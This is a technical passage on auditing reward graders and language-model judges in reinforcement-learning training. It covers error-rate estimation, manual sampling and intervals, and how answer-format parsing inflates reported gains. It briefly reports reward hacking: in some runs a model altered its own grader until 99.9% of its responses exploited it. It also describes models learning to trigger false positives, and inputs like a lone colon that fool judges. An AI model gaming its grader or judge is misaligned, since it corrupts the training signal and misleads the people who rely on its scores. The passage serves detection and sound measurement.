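An audit of a language-model judge also needs adversarial inputs, such as a lone colon or an opening phrase with no answer after it. Gupta and Joshi report that inputs like these raised average false-positive rates to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 14.6% for GPT-4o.

After any fix, the grader should be tested on cases that weren't used to find the bug. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) followed this rule for a grader of scientific command-line tasks. On 1,200 cases kept out of its calibration, the grader accepted 3 of 800 invalid outputs and rejected 6 of 400 valid ones. A blinded human check of 200 cases put both error rates at 2.0%, somewhat higher than the 0.4% and 1.5% measured with constructed labels, though 200 cases are too few to show whether the difference is real.

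### A second grader on the model's own responses

To find out how often each fault will occur, which constructed cases don't show, the developer samples rollouts from the model about to be trained, with the same prompt, temperature and length limit as in training. Each stored record should include the raw response, the reason generation stopped, the extracted answer, the verdict and the grader's version. The raw response is needed because cleaning the text may remove the cause of a rejection, such as a stray full stop.

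A second grader of a different design then grades the same responses. If the training grader uses rules, the second can be a language-model judge. For code, it can be a test suite that someone else wrote. A hybrid built on the first grader is unsuitable because it would repeat all of that grader's false positives.

Suppose that 10,000 rollouts, one for each of 10,000 prompts, give these verdicts:

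| | Second grader accepts | Second grader rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Training grader accepts | 3,900 | 100 |
| Training grader rejects | 1,000 | 5,000 |

Most false negatives are probably among the 1,000 responses that only the second grader accepts, and the first place to look for false positives is the 100 that only the training grader accepts. The ten-to-one ratio shows that the training grader is stricter, but not which grader is right. Overall agreement, 89% here, is less useful because it would be the same if the two counts were swapped.

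Having people settle only the 1,100 disagreements, and treating everything else as correct, would miss any shared errors. Makers of medical tests used to do this when they compared a new test with an older, imperfect one. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) illustrates the problem with an example of 220 patients. The two tests agreed on 211 patients but were both wrong on 7 of those. The new test made 8 errors in total, so checking only the 9 disagreements would have found one of them.

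Changing the older test's results to match the referee's verdicts also makes the new test look better than it is. In the FDA's example, this raises apparent agreement from 95.9% to 99.5%, and the guidance points out that using a coin flip as the referee would raise it too. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, says the method is usually not recommended because its estimates are biased.

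### Drawing the manual sample

The remedy is to check a random sample of the agreements as well. *Some issues in resolution using an imperfect gold standard* derives estimates and intervals for this design and finds that it uses the checks efficiently.

In practice, the developer divides the responses into strata by the two verdicts, the form of the answer and the dataset it came from. Each stratum gets its own random sample. If stratum h holds N_h rejected responses, and people check n_h of them and find c_h correct, the estimated number of correct responses among all the rejections is

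$$\hat C = \sum_h N_h\,\frac{c_h}{n_h}$$

The weights matter because the sample deliberately overrepresents rare forms and disputed cases. Strata also shouldn't be too small. In Xin's study of rollout groups, the estimated correlation between errors on large numbers was 0.0 with 29 groups and 0.66 with 243, so Xin reported no category with fewer than 100 groups.

The people who label the responses shouldn't see either grader's verdict. They need written rules for borderline forms, and two of them should label part of the sample independently. The rules will change as the labeling proceeds. Before settling on the final classification of false positives in the MBPP experiment, Zhang had to void a first manual audit because 8 of its 24 verdicts depended on quirks of the test suites. In a second audit, 6 of 20 programs marked as wrong turned out not to be wrong.

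### A worked example

The simplest version of the sample ignores the second grader and draws 300 responses at random from the 4,000 accepted and 300 from the 6,000 rejected. People find 3 wrong answers among the accepted responses (1%) and 45 correct ones among the rejected (15%). Scaling up gives the whole table:

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 3,960 | 40 | 4,000 |
| Rejected | 900 | 5,100 | 6,000 |
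| Total | 4,860 | 5,140 | 10,000 |

The false-negative rate is 900 out of 4,860, or 18.5%. The false-positive rate is 40 out of 5,140, or 0.8%. J is therefore 1 − 0.185 − 0.008 = 0.81. The model's true accuracy is 48.6%, but the average reward is 40%.

Rates calculated directly from the 600 checked responses would be wrong because accepted responses make up half of the sample but only 40% of the rollouts. The false-negative rate, for example, would be too low, at 45 out of 342, or 13.2%.

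The 3 and the 45 are also subject to chance. For small counts, the usual interval of plus or minus two standard errors works badly. For 3 in 300, it starts below zero. The Wilson score interval, which Xin uses in the rewrite audit, avoids this:

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here p̂ is the share found in the sample, n is the number of checks, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Applying the arithmetic used for the estimates to the endpoints of these intervals gives approximate intervals for the error rates.

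| Quantity | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted responses that are wrong | 1.0% | 0.3% to 2.9% |
| Rejected responses that are correct | 15.0% | 11.4% to 19.5% |
| False-negative rate | 18.5% | 14.7% to 22.8% |
| False-positive rate | 0.8% | 0.3% to 2.2% |
| J | 0.81 | 0.76 to 0.85 |

The margin of error for J is the square root of the sum of the squared margins for the two error rates. Nearly all of the uncertainty in J comes from the false negative rate.

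With the second grader, the same 300 checks of rejected responses give a more precise estimate. Suppose people check 150 of the 1,000 disputed rejections and find 120 correct, then check 150 of the 5,000 responses that both graders rejected and find 3 correct. The estimate is still 1,000 × 0.8 + 5,000 × 0.02 = 900 correct responses, but the interval for the false-negative rate narrows to about 17% to 22%. Both graders rejected 100 of those 900, so checking only the disagreements would have missed them.

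#### If the checks find no errors

If all 300 accepted responses instead turn out to be correct, the earlier 3/n rule supports the claim that at most about 1% of accepted responses are wrong. The grader may still accept some wrong answers.

The false-positive rate, which is the share of wrong responses that the grader accepts, can also differ from the 1%. In the example, up to 40 of the 4,000 accepted responses could be wrong, so the false-positive rate could be up to 0.8%. For a stronger model with 9,500 accepted and 500 rejected responses, up to 1% of the accepted responses, or 95, could be wrong. If 425 of the rejected responses are also wrong, the false-positive rate could be as high as 95 out of 520, or 18%. A strong model gives too few wrong answers to test a grader on, so the developer should add wrong answers from a weaker model or an earlier checkpoint.

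An audit that finds only a few passing programs can miss a high false positive rate. In Zhang's experiment, the audit before training found at most four passing programs for each of three exercises, and none were false positives. During training, more than half of the programs rewarded on these exercises were false positives. Finding no false positives among four programs is compatible with a true rate of up to 60%.

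These intervals assume that the checked responses are independent, but responses to the same prompt aren't. If the 300 checks came from groups of eight and errors had the within-group correlation of 0.53 that Xin estimated, they would carry only about as much information as 64 independent checks, and finding no errors would still be consistent with an error share of nearly 5%. Checking one response per prompt avoids the problem. Otherwise, the interval should come from a bootstrap that resamples whole prompts. Zhang's interval of 36.4% to 60.5% for the share of truly wrong programs comes from this method. Treating the programs as independent would have given roughly 46% to 49%.

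### Repeating the audit as the model changes

During training, the log should record the following at each step, split by dataset and answer form:

- extraction failures and truncated responses
- coverage, with timeouts, parser crashes and infrastructure faults counted separately
- groups in which every reward is 0, and groups in which every reward is 1

Groups that earn only 1s need to be counted separately from groups that earn only 0s. All-1 groups should become more common as the model improves. If all-0 groups stay common for one answer form but disappear for the others, the grader probably can't read that form.

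These counts can't reveal wrong answers that pass, so the developer also needs to audit fresh rollouts. Error rates measured on one model may not hold for another. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured a Gemma judge on answers from two models. Its J was 0.64 and 0.67 on mathematics, but 0.18 and 0.53 on biology. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge working without reference answers that rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. They say graders with reference answers may shift in a similar way, but they call this a hypothesis because almost nobody has measured it during training.

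Fresh rollouts also reveal grading errors that the first audit missed. Zhang's training runs exposed false positives on 74 exercises where the 16 samples per exercise taken before training had shown none.

How often to repeat the audit depends on how quickly training can go wrong. In one set of runs that Gupta and Joshi describe, the model settled on empty responses within about 170 steps, so checking every 500 steps would have caught the problem too late. A full manual audit at the start, middle and end of a run, with an automatic check every few dozen steps, seems a reasonable compromise.

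The automatic check is a trusted score from a slower, more accurate grader that is never used to compute rewards. It should cover the training rollouts, to check whether the model deserved its rewards, as Huang and colleagues did with GPT-4o's grades, and held-out problems, to check whether the model has learned anything that generalizes. Neither measurement can replace the other, since Zhang's weak tests inflated the training reward but barely affected held-out scores.

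### Telling a grader fault from learning

| Training reward | Trusted score on the same rollouts | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Learning | Whether both graders could share an error |
| Rises | Flat or falling | More false positives | Recently accepted responses, for a common phrase or format |
| Flat | Rises | More false negatives | Rejected responses, by answer form |
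| Jumps within a few steps | Barely moves | The model has learned the format | Earlier rollouts, graded with a lenient extractor |
| Drops suddenly on all datasets | Flat | A fault in the infrastructure or a library | Old rollouts, graded again |

The last check is worth running at every checkpoint, using a few hundred stored responses with known labels. The responses don't change, so any change in their grades must come from the grader or its environment.

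A rising reward often reflects partly learning and partly a change in the grader's error rates. The earlier formula for the share of correct responses, (share accepted − FP)/J, separates the two. It is known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language-model judges. If the share of accepted responses in the worked example rises from 40% to 55%, the original error rates imply that true accuracy rose from 48.6% to 67%. But if a fresh audit finds that the false-negative rate has fallen from 18.5% to 5%, because the model now writes its answers in a form the grader can read, true accuracy is only 58%, a rise of 9 points instead of the 19 implied by the old error rates.

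The corrected figure needs a confidence interval that includes uncertainty from both the hand checks and the rollouts, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends. Mistakes in the error rates also distort the corrected figure more as J shrinks, because the formula divides by J. Fiedler describes a case in which a correction applied one model's error rates to both models and ranked them in the wrong order with high confidence. With a J of 0.2, repairing the grader makes more sense than correcting its scores.

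### When to stop and what to regrade

The developer should set a stopping rule that allows for chance before the run. With 1,000 fresh responses per checkpoint and accuracy near 50%, the trusted scores of two checkpoints can differ by about 4 points through sampling alone. One workable rule is to pause when the trusted score has fallen by more than that while the training reward has risen. Another reason to pause is that J is near zero or negative on a dataset or answer form.

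An audit rule that is too strict will stop good runs. If the rule allows no errors in 300 accepted responses, a grader that is wrong on only 0.5% of the responses it accepts will fail 78% of the time. After two failed audits, Zhang required any further test to come with a calculation showing that a sound instrument would pass it at least 80% of the time.

A warning sign can disappear during training even though the problem remains. Gupta and Joshi describe runs in which the model could alter its own grader. Its first attempts failed and became less frequent, but it later succeeded. In one run, 99.9% of responses eventually exploited the grader.

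After fixing a grader, the developer should regrade:

- the constructed cases, including new ones that nobody used to find the bug
- the stored rollouts, to find the step at which the old and new rewards began to differ
- every checkpoint's score, if the faulty grader also chose the best checkpoint
- the pass rates used to select training problems, because a problem may have looked hard only because the grader couldn't read its answer
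- any model responses that the old grader approved as training examples for another model

Regrading doesn't undo updates the model has received. If the differences are rare and look random, it may be fine to continue with the repaired grader. If the model has learned to trigger a false positive, restarting from a checkpoint before the divergence is safer. In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, the trigger often survived occasional correct grading.

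### Errors that both graders share

If a reference answer is wrong, two graders that both use it will reject a correct response, and people who see it while labeling may do the same. Someone should therefore solve part of the manually labeled sample without seeing the reference answers.

Adding more judges helps little if they make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models, used as judges, made such similar mistakes that they were worth about two independent votes. Judges that are good at spotting a weak model's errors can also be poor at spotting a strong model's. Zhang asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro to tell correct programs from false positives without running them. It ranked the correct program higher in 89% of pairs from a small model, but in only 62% of pairs it had written itself (guessing would give 50%). A judge from another company did about as badly on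 those programs, so the errors were probably harder to see, rather than DeepSeek-V4-Pro favoring its own work. Zhang's study covers only short Python exercises and two such judges.

Zhang suggests combining reviewers that fail in different ways and replacing judgement with mechanical checks where possible. In mathematics, such a check could substitute a claimed root back into the equation. An error that looks right to every available reviewer will still go uncounted.

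People reasonably disagree about some responses, such as 12/36 for 1/3. Gupta and Joshi point out that the intended reward is also a choice, because a correct answer reached through faulty steps is a false positive if the reward should reflect valid reasoning. Leaving out disputed cases would bias the estimates. The FDA suggests calculating the results twice when test outcomes are unclear, and the same approach works here. If the 300 rejected responses in the example contained 45 clearly correct ones and 10 disputed ones, the false-negative rate would be 18.5% with all ten counted as wrong and 21.7% with all ten counted as correct. A gap that large is a reason to write a clearer specification before checking more responses.

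### What to report

Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol based on the gaps they found in 58 studies. These are its main items for graders that use reference answers or tests:

| Subject | What to report |
|---|---|
| Grader | Name, version, extraction settings and coverage; for a judge, also its output limit and whether it grades whole responses or parts; the evaluation grader separately |
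| Grading errors | Both error rates, or J, with intervals, on the model's own responses at the start and end of training; whether the errors are random or systematic; adversarial tests of any judge; the share of invalid responses |
| Training | A trusted score beside the reward; the final checkpoint as well as the best one; variation between random seeds; success in one attempt and in several |
| Evaluation | More than one model family; comparison runs with random and format-only rewards; benchmarks newer than the model; results by category |
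| Data | How the reference answers were checked; the stored verdicts and the code |

The protocol also warns against using entropy, a measure of how varied the model's output is, as a sign that training is healthy. Xin would add the parser's runtime version, and the FDA recommends giving counts beside percentages. For the worked example, the entry on grading errors could read: "Before training, hand checks found 3 wrong responses in a sample of 300 from the 4,000 accepted, and 45 correct responses in a sample of 300 from the 6,000 rejected. The false-negative rate was 18.5% (14.7% to 22.8%), the false-positive rate was 0.8% (0.3% to 2.2%), and J was 0.81 (0.76 to 0.85)." A second entry would report the same measures for the end of training.

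## Judging a reported gain when graders differ

Suppose a base model answers 70% of benchmark questions correctly, but the grader can read the final answer in only 60% of its responses. If readability is unrelated to correctness, the model scores 0.70 × 0.60 = 42%. After training, it answers 72% correctly and the grader can read 98% of its responses, so it scores 70.6%. The reported gain is 28.6 points, although the share of correct answers rose by only 2 points.

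A second, more lenient grader can separate the two effects. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, use an identity in which S is the strict grader's score, L is the lenient grader's, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after training:

$$S_1 - S_0 = \bigl[(L_0 - S_0) - (L_1 - S_1)\bigr] + (L_1 - L_0)$$

If the lenient grader can read every response, the gap between the two graders in the example shrinks from 28 points to 1.4. This accounts for 26.6 points of the reported gain, and the gain measured by the lenient grader accounts for the other 2.

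The strict grader scored the model before and after training, so using the same grader throughout doesn't prevent the problem. The grader also has to parse the model's answers about equally well at both points.

### The same responses under four scorers

*Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation*, a post from May 2026, gives a large real example of graders differing. The prompt called for a final line of the form "Answer: X", although the two Qwen3 models tested tend to box their answers. Each model answered every MATH-500 problem eight times, and three scorers graded each model's 4,000 responses. The first two compared text, but the first accepted only an "Answer:" line, while the second also accepted a boxed answer. The third was Math-Verify with its default settings.

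Qwen3-8B scored 18.55% with the first scorer and 78.15% and 96.35% with the other two. On two years of AIME problems, neither Qwen3 model scored above 5% with the first scorer, but both scored between 67% and 80% with Math-Verify.

The post then repeats the scoring after 100 steps of CRISP, a method for shortening a reasoning model's responses. CRISP trains the model to imitate the responses it gives when prompted to be brief, and its objective doesn't reward correct answers. Typical responses from the 8B model shrank from about 4,900 tokens to 2,050.

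| Model | Scorer | Before CRISP | After CRISP | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | "Answer:" line, text comparison | 18.55% | 84.97% | +66.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | "Answer:" line or box, text comparison | 78.15% | 85.70% | +7.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Math-Verify | 96.35% | 93.00% | −3.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | "Answer:" line, text comparison | 35.05% | 84.17% | +49.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | "Answer:" line or box, text comparison | 71.73% | 84.55% | +12.8 |
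| Qwen3-14B | Math-Verify | 94.53% | 91.00% | −3.5 |

Applying the identity twice splits the 8B model's 66.4-point gain into three parts. The model had started to write the "Answer:" line, which almost closed the gap between the first two scorers and contributed 58.9 points. Plainer notation added 10.9 points, because Qwen3 drops LaTeX decoration first when it shortens its responses, and text comparison can match what is left. The score under Math-Verify fell by 3.4 points, which brings the total to 66.4.

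Even that loss is mostly a grading error. Many of the shortened responses have an "Answer:" line and no box, so Math-Verify's default settings miss any answer on that line that isn't a number or plain arithmetic. The fourth scorer adds the second pass described earlier, which also reads the "Answer:" line. It recovered 3.2% of the trained 8B model's responses and 5.5% of the trained 14B model's, but added at most 0.7 points before training.

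These figures imply that under the fourth scorer, the 8B model lost between 0.1 and 0.9 points and the 14B model gained between 1.2 and 1.9 points. So the 14B model's score rises or falls depending on whether Math-Verify runs once or twice.

The post recommends using the same grader for every row of a comparison. This rules out comparing a trained model's score from one grader with a baseline score from another, but every row of the table above already follows the rule.

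### A strict grader on both sides

Chang and colleagues measured the same effect in reinforcement learning. They trained four small models on GSM8K for 100 GRPO steps, with a prompt that asked for the answer after four hash signs. Their strict grader accepts only a number in that position; if there is none, the lenient grader uses the last number in the response.

| Model and prompt | Strict score before | Strict score after | Strict gain | Lenient gain |
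|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, default prompt | 11.1% | 75.4% | 64.3 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, rephrased prompt | 54.4% | 74.5% | 20.1 | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, one worked example | 55.5% | 72.3% | 16.8 | 3.6 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, default prompt | 10.2% | 41.5% | 31.3 | 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, default prompt | 77.7% | 91.6% | 13.9 | −0.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B, default prompt | 65.6% | 85.4% | 19.8 | 4.1 |

Rewording the prompt raised the untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B's score by 43 points, more than two thirds of the gain from training under the default prompt. The gain under lenient grading barely depended on the prompt.

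Two further experiments suggest that the models learned the format from the reward itself, which the identity alone can't show. When the reward no longer required the hash signs, the strict gain for Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from 62.7 points to 7.3. When the prompt and the reward both used a box, which the model already wrote, the gain was 6.9 points instead of 69.1. SmolLM2 gained about 30 points with either format, because it was bad at both to begin with.

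Because a lenient grader makes mistakes too, two people judged a sample of 625 responses from three of the team's comparisons. Based on their labels, the gain in correct answers for Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K was 2.1 to 4.8 points, depending on how unresolved cases are counted. The 95% interval runs from −27 to +30, so the sample was too small to confirm that the model improved at all, but it did show that the gain measured by the strict grader overstated the real one by at least 34 points.

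### The dispute over baselines

In May 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argued in an essay that many reported gains came from badly measured baselines. They examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, three of which used a model's own confidence as the reward. In most of the papers, the score reported for the model before reinforcement learning was well below its official score or its score in a standardized evaluation. Some models scored below the properly measured baseline even after training. The causes they suggested for the low baseline scores include answer formats, parsing, sampling temperature, output limits and the lack of worked examples in the prompt.

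The first and best-known paper on their list is *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025). Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards that have little or nothing to do with correctness, and the model's MATH-500 score rose almost as much as it did with correct grades. They measured the model at 49.4% before this training, while Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured it at 64.3% in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. The last column below subtracts 64.3% from the scores that Shao and colleagues reported after training.

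| Reward | Reported gain | Score after training | Difference from 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 | 78.5% | +14.2 |
| The model's most common answer | 27.1 | 76.5% | +12.2 |
| Correct answers, one training problem | 26.0 | 75.4% | +11.1 |
| Answers that match a wrong label | 24.1 | 73.5% | +9.2 |
| Random | 21.4 | 70.8% | +6.5 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 | 63.2% | −1.1 |

With the higher baseline, the gain from the format reward disappears and the gain from correct grading halves. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a summary of the paper, also notes that correcting the baseline doesn't remove all of the claimed gain.

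The last column isn't a fair estimate of the true gains either, because it takes the two scores from different setups. A prompt and parser that add 15 points to the untrained model might also add a few to the trained ones. Measuring the true gains would require scoring both models' responses in the same way. Chandak and colleagues ask researchers to release their models and individual responses so that others can do this.

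The Spurious Rewards team came closest to replying in a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*. The post acknowledges that papers report different baselines because the model is sensitive to prompts, and states that the team's results hold across several prompts. It also reports that prompting the untrained model with meaningless LaTeX placeholder text raised its MATH-500 score by 19.4 points, more than any standard prompt tested. This supports the critics at least as much as the team, because if filler text can add 19 points, a gain of 20 over the default prompt is weak evidence of better reasoning.

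The share of the 15-point gap between 49.4% and 64.3% that comes from grading is unknown. The gap is too large to be chance, because the untrained model's score varied by only about half a point between runs in the standardized evaluation. The prompt clearly matters, but it changes both how the model reasons and where it writes its answer, so these two scores alone can't separate the effect on grading from the effect on reasoning.

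### Grading, seeds and sampling in re-evaluations

Hochlehnert and colleagues re-evaluated published models with one framework, one grader that parses LaTeX, and settings tuned for each model. They ran the small benchmarks with ten random seeds. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, ran a similar re-evaluation with 32 attempts per problem. Both teams tested three models that others had trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with reinforcement learning, and the AIME 2024 scores the two teams measured for these models are fairly close.

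| Model | Original report | Tu and colleagues | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | 46.7% | 30.9% | 29.7% |
| STILL-3 | 39.3% | 31.5% | 34.7% |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1% | 38.5% | 37.0% |

Hochlehnert and colleagues measured a score of 28.7% for the model all three started from. Against that baseline, Open-RS3's apparent gain of 18 points shrinks to one, while DeepScaleR still gains about 8. DeepScaleR was the only model trained from this starting point that improved clearly across benchmarks.

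Grading probably explains little of the variation in reported scores. On small benchmarks, the standard deviation between seeds was 5 to 15 points. Changing the temperature moved scores by up to 15 points, and changing the computing cluster moved them by up to 8. Switching between two evaluation frameworks, which also changes the prompt and the answer extraction, made no difference for the DeepSeek model and a 4.5-point difference for another model, which is less than one and a half questions on a 30-question exam. These models usually box their answers, so most graders can extract them.

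Neither team changed only the grader, so the exact share of the differences due to grading is unknown. Variation between seeds doesn't fully explain them, because Open-RS3's original score is more than three standard deviations above its average in the re-evaluation, which is unlikely for a single run. Picking the best of several runs or checkpoints could produce such a score.

Re-evaluation can raise a score as well as lower it. Tu and colleagues found that one NVIDIA model scored 8.7 points lower than reported on Minerva but 6.4 points higher on AMC 2023. They treat the differences as evidence of how sensitive evaluation is, because the original reports also used different sampling budgets and ways of averaging.

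### Format-only rewards as a control

A reward for format alone, like the phrase reward described earlier, shows how much of a gain doesn't require correct grades. In *Spurious Rewards*, the format reward produced a gain of 13.8 points, compared with 29.1 for correct grades, so about 15 points depended on the grades being right.

The other 13.8 points are not purely a format gain, because the format reward also made Qwen2.5-Math-7B write Python more often. The model often writes code and makes up its output, and unlike most models it is more accurate when it does so. After 150 steps, about three quarters of the improvement came from 152 problems on which the model had switched from prose to code. When Shao and colleagues rewarded boxes only in responses without Python, the gain vanished.

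The control's result also depends on when training stops. The format reward had added 22 points by step 150, but only 13.8 by step 300. The result varies by model too, as noted earlier for Llama and OLMo. In a revised abstract from February 2026, Shao and colleagues write that the large gains from random rewards on Qwen models "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

#### Wrong labels that were right

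As described earlier, Zhu and Kang found that 16.4% of the labels used in the run with wrong labels were in fact correct. That run gained only 5 points less than the run with correct labels. Others took this as evidence that training tolerates bad grades, but the data behind it contained grading errors.

They then trained the same base model again, using only the wrong labels. It scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC than it did with clean labels. It also did no better than a model trained with a format-only reward, which checks only for a boxed answer.

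The 16.4% probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the two papers. In Zhu and Kang's runs, the loss grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels to 9.8 with 100%. If the loss grows linearly between those two points, replacing 16.4% of the wrong labels with right ones would recover about 1.5 points. The papers differ by 4 points, so differences in training or evaluation may account for the rest.

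Their other results are also evidence that training doesn't tolerate wrong labels well. With half of the labels wrong, models trained with five modified algorithms still scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below those trained with ordinary GRPO on clean data. Correcting the 600 database-query tasks described earlier raised accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 points across five models. Training on random integers as labels left the model 6.7 to 27.8 points worse than before. Such labels rarely match the model's answer, but when one does, the rewarded answer is almost certainly wrong.

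### Regrading released models

*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) compares released models with their base models to find out how much of a gain comes from the grader, whereas Hugging Face's regrading of the Open LLM Leaderboard compared models with each other. Lyu uses benchmarks outside mathematics, where a higher score after math training usually counts as evidence that the model's reasoning has improved more generally.

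Lyu generated responses from each pair of models and scored them with answer extractors copied from public code, then rescored the same responses with a second extractor that accepted an answer either in a box or stated plainly in the text. On 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, a base model typically ended with "The correct answer is B)", while the trained model wrote `\boxed{B}`. The measured gain was 30.6 points with an extractor that reads only boxes and 9.8 points with the second extractor.

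The gain was only 1.0 with the Qwen2.5-Math extractor, which also takes letters from the text. It extracted some of the base model's answers that Lyu's missed, so even 9.8 is probably too high. With a fourth extractor, which looks for an "Answer:" line, there was a loss of 1.8.

Across three multiple-choice benchmarks and four pairs of 7B models, the average gain was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 with Lyu's. In the pooled results, 82% of the gain reported by the public extractors came from format (95% interval 77% to 87%). The estimate was 77% when language models read a sample of the responses without knowing which model wrote them.

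The 82% comes from a narrow set of conditions:

- All four trained models come from the SimpleRL projects, and most of the comparisons use extractors that look in the box first. With the Qwen2.5-Math extractor, the share was 56%.
- For one pair on one benchmark, a different prompt lowered the share from 88% to 31%.
- For a 32B model trained with DAPO, the share was 2%, with an interval from −19% to 20%. Its base model already boxed nearly every answer when the prompt asked for a box.

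Lyu also didn't reproduce the original papers' evaluations, so readers can't subtract the 82% from the gains those papers reported. But the risk is common. In a survey of 18 recent releases, 13 of 17 such multiple-choice results came from an extractor reading generated text.

On MATH-500 and GSM8K, the format gain was close to zero for extractors that read boxed answers. About 96% of the responses in which Lyu's extractor found an answer contained a box, both before and after training. Chang and colleagues similarly found that Qwen2.5-1.5B gained little when the task used boxes but a great deal when it used hash signs. Format gains are largest where the grader requires a format the base model doesn't usually produce.

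### Gains that survive a fixed grader

Many gains shrink but don't disappear when the grader can parse both models' answers. When Chang and colleagues scored their GSM8K responses with Math-Verify, Qwen2.5-1.5B, SmolLM2 and OLMo-2 each still gained about 4 points, with intervals that excluded zero, while Qwen2.5-7B gained nothing.

Some gains are much larger. In the re-evaluation by Hochlehnert and colleagues, SimpleRL-Zoo raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64.3% to 76.9% on MATH-500, and Open-Reasoner-Zero raised Qwen2.5-7B from 64.6% to 83.9%. Format could still contribute to these gains, because the evaluation doesn't report how often the grader found an answer in the base models' responses. Regrading also can't detect contamination, since every grader would mark a memorized answer correct.

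*Mirage or Method?* suggests that correct grading matters most on hard tasks. Training with inaccurate rewards or a single example worked mainly on tasks that the model could already solve in a few attempts. On harder tasks, these methods had little effect, while ordinary training with correct rewards still worked. A gain on a task that the base model rarely solves, even in many attempts, is therefore harder to explain by a change in answer format.

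Learning the format is arguably a real improvement, because a program that calls a model can't use a correct answer it can't find. Training also made the format more reliable. Across the three GSM8K prompts in the earlier table, the untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B scored between 11.1% and 55.5%, while the trained one scored between 72.3% and 75.4%.

But a reworded prompt or one worked example provides a large part of this gain without any training. Lyu cites an experiment that adapted every model, including the base models, to a benchmark's format and style of question. Most of the difference between the trained models and their base models then disappeared. The adaptation changed the models' weights, so it may have taught them more than format.

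The answer format a model learns in training can also interfere with grading. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B put an answer after the hash signs in 95% of its responses when the prompt asked for it. After training with boxes, that share fell by 35 to 74 percentage points in four of five runs, and nearly all the responses without hash signs used a box instead. On MATH-500, a model trained with hash signs boxed the correct answer and then wrote a wrong one after the hash signs in 67 of 500 responses, including one where it worked out −50 but reported 50.

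### Questions to ask of a reported gain

Until papers follow a protocol like the one Gupta and Joshi propose, a reader can ask:

- **Did the same grader score both models?** The paper should name its version and settings. A baseline copied from another paper usually comes from a different grader.
- **How often did the grader find an answer in the base model's responses?** If the rate is much lower than for the trained model, part of the gain is format.
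- **Do other evaluations give the base model a similar score?** A baseline 15 points below theirs needs an explanation.
- **Does a better prompt or a few worked examples close the gap?** If so, training may have added little beyond format.
- **How much does a format-only reward achieve?** The answer is more useful if the paper tests more than one model family.
- **Is the gain larger than the variation between seeds?** On a 30-question exam, one more correct answer adds 3.3 points.
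- **Are the individual responses available?** With them, anyone can run a second grader without repeating the training.
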